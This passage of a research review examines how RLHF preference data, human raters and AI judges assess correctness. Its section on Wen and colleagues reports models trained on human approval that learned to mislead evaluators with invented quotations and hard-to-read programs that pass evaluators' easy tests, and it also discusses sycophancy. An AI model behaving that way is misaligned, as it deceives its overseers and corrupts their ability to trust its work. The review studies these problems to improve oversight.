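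Nash learning from human feedback achieves that limit. It drops the score and searches for a policy whose answers no other policy can beat more than half the time. With a KL penalty, RLHF does exponentially worse than Nash learning, and RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if developers don't draw the compared answers independently. This is a good reason to prefer Nash learning when raters disagree, but Nash learning would also choose strategy A rather than C, because A beats both rivals on two queries out of three.

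Collecting more comparisons from each rater can help when raters disagree. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per rater, under some conditions on how preferences vary, reveal the whole mix of opinion, while one reveals very little. More comparisons don't help with the problem that Zhao and colleagues pose, because their training method already has every possible comparison.

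A reward model with limited freedom can rank two answers in the opposite order from every rater. For example, suppose the model can measure only length. Every rater prefers a correct answer of 200 words to a wrong one of 210, and prefers a thorough answer of 800 words to either. The best fit to these preferences rewards length, so the wrong answer scores higher than the correct one. Halpern and colleagues review a proof that this can happen for a broad class of loss functions whenever the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and a later result extends it to richer models. Real reward models have far more freedom than the one in this example, so how often this happens in practice is an open question.

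### Backtracking as a test case

Zhao and colleagues argue that careful reasoning behaves like strategy C. Their main example is backtracking, where a model stops and rechecks a step. This makes answers longer on easy problems but helps when the model has made a mistake.

They first tested how well such habits protect a model from errors by interfering with two 7-billion-parameter models during reasoning and mathematics problems. Inserting the word "not" every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) cut the accuracy of an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 40% to 28%. A Qwen model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a model known for its long reasoning, stayed at 56%. Deleting a few characters at the same intervals lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 16 points and the reasoning model's by 8.

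They then examined backtracking in DeepSeek-R1 and found that the vast majority of instances served no purpose: the model tried to fix a correct step, expressed doubt about one, or dropped a sound approach. The evidence is thin, because it comes from ten questions and another language model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, classified the instances with only light spot checks. They told Gemini that the aim was to count unnecessary backtracking by a model "who is still rather dumb". They also told it to count any check that found no error as superfluous, which is a harsh standard because a check can be a sensible precaution even when it finds nothing wrong.

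*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, had similar results. It examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching an answer, using 3,427 solutions from each. More than 90% of the later reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The text after the first answer made up 17–48% of the total and added between 1.4 and 3.5 points of accuracy. The study did not count corrections made before the first answer, so it may have missed the most useful ones.

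They also found that imitating reflective solutions helps, though apparently not by teaching models to correct themselves. Given the same amount of training text, models trained on solutions with six candidate answers were about 4 points more accurate than models trained on solutions cut off at the first answer. Nearly all of the gain came from more accurate first answers. This supports the claim that reflection is worth reinforcing, but weakens Zhao and colleagues' explanation of why. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a more direct benefit in models that reason in internal states instead of words. Accuracy was 34% higher on the questions where those models reversed themselves, and 52% of reversals ended on the correct answer.

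In the experiment closest to RLHF, Zhao and colleagues tested whether raters penalise backtracking. They took 50 questions each from MATH, a set of competition problems, and LiveBench, a broader benchmark that includes logic puzzles. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered each question ten times, at a setting that makes its answers unusually varied. The researchers picked one correct answer with backtracking and one without, and had a judge choose between them. They used two sets of instructions. One closely followed those that Ouyang and colleagues gave their human raters. The other simply told the judge that both solutions were correct and asked which was better.

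| Answers compared | Instructions | LiveBench: direct / backtracking preferred | MATH: direct / backtracking preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest direct, longest backtracking | Detailed | 52% / 41% | 78% / 22% |
| Shortest direct, longest backtracking | Brief | 70% / 30% | 94% / 6% |
| Shortest of each kind | Detailed | 56% / 44% | 72% / 28% |
| Shortest of each kind | Brief | 70% / 30% | 78% / 22% |

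Gemini 2.0 Pro was the judge in all of these. A different judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, preferred the direct answer 72–78% of the time across both datasets and both sets of instructions.

On MATH the preference is clear, and it remains even when the backtracking answer is as short as possible. On LiveBench with the detailed instructions it is weak, and with at most 50 pairs, splits of 52 to 41 and 56 to 44 could easily be due to chance. The wording of the instructions also matters a good deal. The detailed instructions list avoiding "overly long or rambling answers" as part of being helpful, but a developer could just as easily tell raters to ignore unnecessary checks. No human took part, so the figures describe two language models' preferences, which may not match those of paid raters.

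Zhao and colleagues also used only pairs in which both answers were correct, and preferring the shorter of two correct solutions is reasonable. In the ten-problem example, this is like looking only at the six problems that both strategies solve. The harm depends on how often backtracking wins because the direct answer is wrong, and on how many such pairs the preference data contain. Zhao and colleagues did not measure either, and they did not train a model on the judge's choices. They showed a penalty for backtracking in simulation, but not that it outweighs the reward for solving more problems.

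Developers could also show raters only the final answer, so that backtracking wouldn't make a response look worse. But raters often need to see the working to catch a mistake.

### Ties and a few absolute scores

As one remedy, Zhao and colleagues suggest having raters declare a tie unless one answer is significantly better. In the three-query example, treating 1 and 0.9 as equal makes C win by 4 points to 3.

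For answers that are simply right or wrong, ties remove the problem completely. Count a win as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0, and let u be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If raters judge correctness and nothing else, A's result against B on any query is

½ + (u(A) − u(B)) / 2

Averaged over queries, this is ½ plus half the difference in accuracy, so the most accurate strategy gets the most Borda points. In the ten-problem example, the cautious strategy now has three wins and seven ties, and beats the direct one by 6.5 points to 3.5. The theorems are therefore no obstacle when only correctness matters and raters can recognise it. They apply when quality comes in degrees, or when raters break ties on other grounds. This is why Zhao and colleagues, who are mainly interested in tasks such as research reports and trip planning, regard ties as a narrow solution.

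They are more hopeful about adding a few absolute scores to the comparisons. They cite a result from voting theory that a number of scores proportional to log² m, where m is the number of strategies, keeps distortion below a constant that does not depend on m. So few scores are enough because the ranking allows a binary search. Once a rater has scored the best answer, about log₂ m more scores locate the point in the ranking where the value falls below half of that score. Repeating the search for a quarter, an eighth and so on, down to 1/m, brings the total to about log₂ m searches. Every value that matters is then known to within a factor of two. For 1,000 strategies this comes to about 100 scores.

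Zhao and colleagues do not specify whether the count applies to each query or to the whole dataset. The search has to restart for each voter, and here the voters are queries, so the total could be large. The scores must also measure the right thing. For a mathematics problem, a useful absolute score is roughly a label of right or wrong, and someone has to check the answer to assign it.

Whitfill and Slocum tested a more extensive version of this remedy, with a stated payment for every pair. In one experiment, raters chose between two models that differed on only three prompts, so that they could reasonably judge each model as a whole. Training on payments favoured the raters' preferred model in 90% of cases, compared with 83% for training on choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on payments favoured the preferred model 92% of the time.

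The advantage was smaller when Whitfill and Slocum trained a full chatbot on the amounts that raters said they would pay. On new pairs, this chatbot produced the preferred answer about as often as one trained on choices (51.6% against 51.1%). It did slightly better on pairs that another language model judged to differ in substance (47.2% against 44.8%) and worse on pairs judged to differ in style (55.6% against 66.7%).

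## Experiments with human raters checking answers and code

The theorems about strategies assume raters who never make a mistake. Real raters read quickly and can't check everything, so they approve some wrong answers, and training a model on their approval could make them approve more. Wen and colleagues measured both effects in 2024, using about 150 hours of human checking. Their experiment is the most direct of its kind, although a later re-examination of the code found serious faults in half of the experiment.

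### Checking against the clock

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading dataset in which several people working without a time limit had determined the right answer. The wrong option was the one most of them had found tempting. In the second task, a model wrote Python programs for exercises from the APPS collection. Each exercise comes with unit tests, which run a program on a given input and compare the output with the expected one. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its exercise, 34 on average.

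The models were small, with 7 billion parameters, and had already learned to imitate good answers. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one version on a reward model fitted to human verdicts on single answers, and another on a reward model fitted to about 39,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model. In a pilot study, people checking programs had written an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one, so Wen and colleagues rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator's verdicts and another's. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the evaluators' verdicts.

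Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, evaluated the reading answers, and 10 engineering and computer science students evaluated the programs. They had three minutes for each reading answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. Wen and colleagues had hired more people but dropped those who did badly in a trial round, for example by agreeing with everything. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. For 250 questions per task, they judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which.

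| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | False acceptance, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on single answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the two rates are for the same questions. After one kind of training, evaluators judged answers to the reading questions less accurately than chance.

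The evaluators were diligent. On the reading questions, they used the full three minutes for answers from both models, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three rows, so the result does not come from a few gullible people. The statistical evidence is weakest for programming, which had only ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049.

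### How wrong programs passed

Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test that an evaluator wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests, even though the model had no access to them. In one case, a program passed four tests and the evaluator was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. It would have had about a 0.5% chance of passing four APPS tests drawn at random. People tend to test small, ordinary inputs, and training had rewarded programs for handling the easiest inputs.

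The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators stopped trying to follow the logic and relied on their tests. For one problem, the original model's program passed 58.1% of the APPS tests, and the evaluator spotted a missing condition by reading it. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%, but the evaluator couldn't follow it and accepted it after it passed three tests the evaluator had written. The trained model also made fewer of the errors that evaluators look for first, such as code that might read past the end of a list.

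On the reading task, both models invented evidence, but the trained model's evidence was more persuasive and included made-up quotations full of statistics. The trained model also defended one answer throughout, whereas the original model sometimes switched from one answer to the other. Wen and colleagues tried to detect the wrong programs automatically from the model's internal activity. The method works almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on these programs.

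### What the rewards could measure

For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained the same starting models with true correctness as the reward, and had people judge answers to 160 of the 250 questions. This time correctness improved. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and false acceptance rose much less than under the other rewards. The training algorithm could therefore teach correctness when the reward measured it.

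The reading half of this comparison is less convincing than the programming half. The reward for reading covered only the choice of answer, so training did not encourage good arguments, and evaluators often marked themselves as unsure. Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as withholding approval, so false acceptance stayed low partly because the arguments were poor. In programming, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched correctness better.

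In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a deeper problem in the reading experiment's code: the reward model never received the passage, and the policy received only about the first 480 tokens. According to the language model GPT-4o, that was too little text to determine the answer to 86–88% of the questions. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, each model ended up choosing the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

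They then gave both models the full passage, which required a newer policy with room for longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering and told the reward model to judge whether the answer was correct. With these changes, training on the Chatbot Arena reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

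Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, because people in a hurry can't check a long text either. That is true of some rating work, but their own evaluators had the passage, and they didn't mention in the paper that the reward model lacked it. Without the passage, a reward model can score an argument only on how it sounds, so it is unsurprising that the policy learned to produce arguments that sound right.

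Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study, so its finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models still stands. But it is now doubtful whether ordinary preference training would produce such models. The 72% also comes from a single setting and possibly a single run, with a reward model explicitly instructed to look for correctness.

The programming result has held up better, although Chandna and colleagues did not retrain that model. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off before the end, and a limit of 384 tokens on the programs may have encouraged dense code. The reward came from two unit tests, which are a weak check, and not from a model of anyone's preferences. The experiment shows what a policy learns from the kind of check a hurried person makes, and it would apply equally to a developer who wrote too few tests.

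The evaluators also judged answers one at a time. Comparing two answers may be easier, because raters can look for errors where the answers differ, but it may be harder if the wrong answer is more polished.

### Why agreement is a poor guide to accuracy

Nobody knows the ground truth for most preference data, so developers usually report how often raters agree with each other. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% agreement among the raters who produced their training data and 77.3% among a second group, who were hired without the screening test that the first group had to pass.

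To see what such a figure could say about accuracy, suppose that exactly one answer in each pair is correct, and that each rater picks it with probability p. If their mistakes are independent, two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

chance of agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 72.6% then corresponds to an accuracy of about 84%. But if raters make the same mistakes, for instance because they all trust a confident tone, they can agree on every comparison and be wrong on all of them. Agreement can therefore rule out random clicking but not shared errors.

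Raters also disagree with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten people repeated comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, with a margin of error of about ±11 points for the 75 comparisons. They were judging taste rather than correctness. Slight preferences were the least stable, and the researchers used only strong preferences to test their models.

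Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets. In the first, one rater saw the same exchange three times, a user saying hello and the chatbot greeting them back, and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the second, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing but were worded differently, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

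Such inconsistency doesn't always average out. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters judged requests to be 13 points less harmful on average, and that removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. People can reasonably waver about harm, so these results don't show how often a rater would change their mind about a sum. Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable where one answer is clearly better, and they point out that a rater who misunderstands the criterion in the same way every time will look perfectly consistent.

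### Confidence, length and flattery

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people notice. First, one group of crowdworkers marked ten types of error in 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, while another group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and departures from the source lowered it much less. If preference data show the same pattern, training on them will favor guessing over declining when the model may be wrong.

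Hosking and colleagues then gave language models hidden instructions to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Crowdworkers marked errors in the texts, and Hosking and colleagues checked a sample of 300 for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, with more missed in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. The cautious texts contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, perhaps because they were shorter and claimed less, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more.

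This reversal would be hard to explain as a slight difference in strictness, even though the researchers' own check is not an independent standard. Evidence that training passes the bias on to models is weaker. Overall scores rose with perceived assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), but good answers may just seem more assertive. Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models that people scored equally highly. But it also differed from them in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call this finding preliminary.

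Programmers can also miss the errors in a technical answer and like it for its length and style. Kabir, Kou and Udo-Imeh (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, collected ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other. They found wrong information in 52% of the answers, though current models make far fewer mistakes, and judged 77% to be wordy. People in their user study overlooked the wrong information 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in only 35% of cases, but when they did, it was for its thoroughness and well-written style.

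A preference for long answers can also carry over into training. Wen and colleagues cite an experiment by Singhal and colleagues (2023), in which a reward model learned from people's votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The policy trained with that reward model wrote longer but worse answers.

Sycophancy, or telling people what they already believe, is harder to detect because the rater is the one being flattered. The best-known study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, found that training a model to be helpful made it more sycophantic, according to Wen and colleagues. In its human studies, however, the model was explicitly instructed to deceive people, so they measure what a model can do when told to mislead, not what ordinary training teaches it. Lambert asks whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge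 the answers. A rater who believes something false and asks about it may well prefer the answer that agrees. Someone else could judge more neutrally, but would find it hard to sustain a live conversation.

### More time and more expertise

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024) had contractors review short programs written by ChatGPT, into which other contractors had inserted subtle bugs. The reviewers came from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data and had a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up, and they spent about fifty minutes on each program, but they caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than language models did. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to the limited time spent on each review, then to gaps in knowledge, for example of a particular software library, and lastly to the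 difficulty of the bugs. The bugs were harder than usual because the contractors who inserted them had checked that an AI reviewer sometimes missed them.

Expertise helps most where there is a definite result to check. *IMProofBench* (2025) had mathematicians grade AI answers to research-level problems, and several people independently graded the same 43 questions. Two graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but 66.7% of the time on whether the reasoning contained faulty logic. The second figure could be close to chance. If each grader found faulty logic in a fifth of the answers at random, two of them would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

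Experts agree somewhat more when they only have to give a proof a single verdict. In *GTBench* (2026), a test on graph theory, three experts judged whether AI proofs were correct. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.68 for one way of prompting the models and 0.61 for another. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. So even specialists with no incentive to rush disagree about a fair number of proofs, and labels from only one of them will contain errors.

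Better labels are possible but expensive. *QEDBENCH* (2026) recruited 48 people with doctoral-level training in mathematics or theoretical computer science and gave them only problems from the areas in which they publish. Where possible, two people graded each problem and marked the location of errors, and a third settled disagreements. This took more than 1,000 hours. Ordinary preference training uses tens of thousands of comparisons, and Lambert notes that developers already have to book raters for mathematics and programming weeks in advance. It would also be wasteful to have an expert spend that long on an answer and then record only that it was better than another one.

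### Help from AI critiques

McAleese and colleagues used RLHF to train a language model, CriticGPT, to write reviews that point out bugs in code, but they based the comparisons on known errors. A contractor inserted a bug into a program and described it, so they knew what a good review should mention when they ranked several AI reviews of the program. When the bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes rather than inserted ones, contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63% of the time.

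CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Contractors who edited its reviews caught about as many problems as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms. People working with CriticGPT wrote much more complete reviews than people without it.

McAleese and colleagues also tested CriticGPT beyond programming, where it found errors in ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second rater read the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

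The results were worse in the one experiment that resembles a preference comparison with a known right answer. McAleese and colleagues collected pairs of programs for competition problems, where one program passed all the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to say which program had passed, without running the code. They became less accurate as the problems got harder, and AI critiques did not significantly help them. So even experienced programmers can find it hard to tell which of two programs is correct when they see both.

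These conditions were unfavourable to both the contractors and the critic. Running the programs would have exposed some failures immediately. McAleese and colleagues had sampled the models many times to find solutions to such hard problems, but gave the critic only one attempt at each review. The critic was also an early version, about the size of GPT-4. Much stronger models now exist and might well do better.

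Catching more bugs should give better preference data, but McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on the improved labels to find out. They warn that critics may replace some human biases with new ones. If many raters rely on the same critic, they will tend to miss the same errors, and their agreement will go up.

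## Tests of AI judges and reward models on answers known to be right or wrong

An expert can need most of an hour to check a hard answer properly, so developers often have a language model compare answers instead. They can measure how well this judge works because many mathematics and programming questions come with a known answer or a set of tests. They show the judge one right and one wrong answer to the same question and count how often it picks the right one. Testing a reward model on the same pairs can show how much it has learned about correctness from preference data.

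### How JudgeBench works

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* from college-level exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming contests, all with known answers. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and a program marked the answers. Tan and colleagues dropped every question that GPT-4o got right every time or wrong every time, and paired a right answer with a wrong one for each of the rest. After further filtering, they had 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming.

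Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so their styles are too similar for a judge to succeed by recognising a familiar one. The pairs are also hard, because a model that solves a question only some of the time will probably struggle to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. The marking program had marked some correct answers wrong because of their formatting, so a judge could have picked the answer marked correct by avoiding the badly formatted one. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model also mark the answers, and removed those on which the model and the program disagreed.

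Judges often favour the first answer or the second because of its position. Each judge was therefore given every pair twice, with the order swapped. It scored a point if it chose the right answer both times, or once with a tie the other time. It scored nothing if it reversed its choice when the order changed.

Under this rule, a judge that flips a coin each time scores only 25%, because it has to pick the right answer twice (½ × ½). A judge that always picks the first answer scores zero. A judge that always picks the longer answer makes the same choice in both orders, so it scores about 50% if length has nothing to do with correctness. Tan and colleagues treat 50% as random guessing, which is correct only for a judge like this one. A judge that recognises the right answer in a third of the pairs and flips coins for the rest also scores 50% (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4).

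Reward models score each answer separately, so order can't affect them and their chance level is 50%. These are some of the results:

| Judge or reward model | Score from coin flips | All pairs | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, brief prompt | 25% | 50.9% | 66.1% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4o, answers the question itself first | 25% | 56.6% | 75.0% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, same prompt | 25% | 64.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% |
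| o3-mini at high effort, same prompt | 25% | 80.9% | 87.5% | 100% |
| JudgeLM-7B, trained to be a judge | 25% | 25.1% | 32.1% | 11.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, reward model | 50% | 64.3% | 83.9% | 50.0% |
| GRM-Gemma-2B, reward model | 50% | 59.4% | 64.3% | 54.8% |

These models are old now, but the reward model scores are still evidence about preference data. Tan and colleagues were impressed that a small reward model scored 62.3% when its underlying language model scored 40.9% as a judge. Most of that lead may come from the scoring rule, because coin flips would score about 50% on the reward model's test and 25% on the judge's. The reward model is therefore 12 points above chance and the judge is 16 points above.

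The five reward models in the test did fairly well on mathematics, scoring 64–84%, but on programming four of them got exactly half of the 42 pairs right. What these models had learned from preferences didn't help them tell a working program from a subtly broken one by the same author. Reward models had scored up to 97% on an older test that included mathematics and code. According to Tan and colleagues, this was probably because developers had trained them on some of the same data.

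Leike and colleagues based their research agenda on the assumption that evaluating an answer is easier than producing one. The results also bear on this assumption, because Tan and colleagues had four models solve the questions as well as judge the pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of the questions and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly, and the other three models also had similar overall scores on the two tasks. All four were better at judging mathematics than at doing it, but worse at judging programs than at writing them. Claude solved 88.1% of the programming questions and judged 64.3% of the programming pairs correctly. The rule about order lowers the judging scores, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it gives little reason to expect that a model can reliably judge programs just because it can write them.

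A JudgeBench score also depends on which model wrote the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% as a judge on the first set of pairs, but 44.8% on a second set that Tan and colleagues built from Claude's own answers.

### Judges that reason before answering

Judges improved greatly between 2024 and 2026, mainly because newer models reason at length before giving a verdict. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in early 2025, lets the user choose how much it reasons, and its JudgeBench score rose from 70.6% at low effort to 76.6% at medium and 80.9% at high. The extra reasoning raised its score from 69% to 90% on logic puzzles, but only from 63% to 68% on general knowledge, where a judge can't always work out a fact it doesn't know.

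*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a larger and harder test for programming, with 5,352 answer pairs based on contest problems. Stronger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote the answers, so the mistakes are subtler. Depending on the task, a judge has to pick the working program, the successful repair of a broken program, or the correct test case, without running code. Jiang and colleagues averaged the results over both orders of each pair, so random guessing scores 50%.

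Of the 26 judges, those that didn't reason at length mostly scored below 60%, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 59.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons at length, scored 82.1%. Even the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B scored 65.6%, while a judge nearly nine times its size that Meta had trained specifically for judging scored 56.4%. Such training didn't reliably help reasoning models either. RM-R1-32B, which was trained as a judge, scored 62.6%, while the general-purpose Qwen3-32B scored 72.4%. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the data used to train judges contain too little code and mostly reflect general human preferences.

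They also report that Gemini 2.5 Pro was already close to perfect on JudgeBench's programming pairs in 2025, so those pairs can no longer separate the best judges. Harder pairs still show differences between judges. Gemini chose the right program in only 62% of the code generation pairs that Jiang and colleagues classed as hard, and some other reasoning judges did worse than chance on them. But Jiang and colleagues selected the hard pairs based on which ones leading judges got wrong, which partly explains the low scores.

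Prompting can get an older model to reason more. Morandi (2026), in *RTLC*, told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to explain the topic to a beginner and look for gaps in its explanation before judging. That raised its accuracy on the JudgeBench pairs from 64.6% to 74.0%. A majority vote over ten such attempts reached 77.7%, and having the model review all ten and write a final verdict reached 78.6%. Morandi scored a single verdict per pair, so chance is 50% and these figures can't be compared with those in the table.

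Judges have more trouble catching the mistakes of stronger models. Jiang and colleagues compared twelve judges on programs by different models. On average, the judges chose correctly in 79.5% of pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but in only 62.1% of those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of this gap comes from the difficulty of the problems, because each pair needs a wrong answer and a strong model fails mostly on hard ones. Under either explanation, a policy that improves during training will produce pairs that are harder to judge than the ones the developer used to test the judge.

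### When a change of order matters

Judges that reason before answering can still be affected by the order of the options. In Jiang and colleagues' test, swapping the two programs changed the accuracy of some judges by as much as 14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured the second program in all three tasks, while Qwen3-32B favoured one position when judging programs and the other when judging repairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was affected least.

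Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that researchers overstate the importance of verdicts that change with the order of the texts. They had six small models compare school texts by how easy they were to understand, and student essays by quality, and then used the results to rank the texts. Verdicts flipped mostly when two texts were nearly equal, where a flip does little harm to the ranking. When the order changed, Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of the school text pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 78%, yet their rankings correlated almost equally well with the teachers' ranking (0.68 and 0.69, respectively).

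This is a good argument about essays, but it doesn't apply well to correctness. If one answer is right and the other is wrong, they are not close in quality, even if they look alike, and a judge that reverses its choice has failed to find the error. Brocai and Becker expect their point to matter less in mathematics and programming when the answers are well separated.

Order effects are among the easier faults to deal with. Shuffling the order of the answers turns these effects into random noise, which averages out with more data. A developer can also ask the judge twice, swapping the answers the second time, and discard the verdicts that change. Neither method helps when a judge prefers the same wrong answer in both positions.

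### Picking one answer out of many

Developers often need to pick the best of several answers, which takes more than one comparison. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, had a model write eight solutions to a problem and ran a knockout tournament between them. Five verifiers voted on each match. They were copies of one model with different instructions, such as to look for mistakes or check the use of domain knowledge. Each verifier saw the two solutions in both orders and could abstain.

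In matches between a correct solution and an incorrect one, the majority vote favored the correct one 78.4–92.3% of the time. The lowest figure was for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and the highest was for naming a legal chess move. The figures for competition mathematics were between 83% and 90%. The verifiers were smaller and cheaper than the models whose work they judged.

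The tournaments also beat a reward model. When GPT-5.2 wrote the solutions to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the tournament's choice was right for 82.7% of problems. The solution that a leading 2025 reward model scored highest was right for 68.0%, barely more than the most common of the eight answers (66.0%).

A judge that is right in most matches of a tournament can still pick the wrong winner, because a correct solution may have to win several matches. Guan and Du studied this with sixteen solutions per problem. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.2 produced at least one correct solution for 28% of the questions, and the tournament selected a correct one for 15.3%, a little over half as many. On problems from the HMMT competition, the tournament missed a correct solution only 1.1% of the time. Having several correct solutions among the sixteen helps, because eliminating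 one early then matters less.

A tournament picks a winner even when every entrant is wrong. Every solution was wrong for 57% of the HMMT problems and 72% of the exam questions with GPT-5.2, so comparing solutions more skillfully could not have helped. Comparisons only rank answers relative to each other, which is also why a Bradley–Terry score has no fixed zero. JudgeBench and CodeJudgeBench don't test cases where every answer is wrong, because each of their pairs contains exactly one right answer.

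Having judges grade each answer separately would fill the gap if they did it well, but they often give a right answer and a wrong one the same grade. When Jiang and colleagues had judges grade single programs from 1 to 5, about half of the pairs of one working and one broken program ended in a tie. The reasoning model QwQ-32B gave the working program the higher grade in 46% of pairs, the broken one in 7%, and the same grade to both in 47%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that comparison suits programming better. Judges are right more often when they compare, but this may be partly because a judge that has to choose can pick the working program on weak evidence that the other is broken. A judge deciding whether to accept a single program has to determine whether it is actually broken.

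### Proofs without a final answer

A grader can check a numerical answer by comparing it with the known one, but has to check every line of a proof. Formal proof systems can do this for proofs written in their own language. Most proofs are written in ordinary prose, so an expert or an AI judge has to check them.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on AI-written proofs of Olympiad-level problems that human experts had graded. The models saw only the problem and the proof. The paper measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct proofs a model accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects. A model that accepts every proof or rejects every proof scores 50%. Averaged over three prompts, the models scored between 76.6% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 87.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro).

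The wording of the prompt mattered a lot. A prompt that required a strict check of every step lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%. Under this prompt, most judges accepted almost no flawed proofs, but they also rejected many correct ones.

The smaller models' main weakness was false acceptance, which Naik and colleagues call a "false negative" because they treat finding an error as the positive result. The smaller models' false acceptance rates were 13.3 points higher than those of the leading models, while their false rejection rates were almost the same. Naik and colleagues read some of the false acceptances and found two common patterns. Sometimes the judge repeated the faulty step in its own analysis and accepted it. At other times it identified a missing justification, made one up, and passed the proof as if the author had supplied it.

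The second habit, repairing a proof while judging it, is understandable. Mathematicians skip steps all the time, and a reader who can fill a gap often doesn't regard it as one. But a judge that repairs a proof is grading its own work along with the author's. Naik and colleagues made use of this habit by prompting the judge to repair the proof and then reject it if it needed any real repair.

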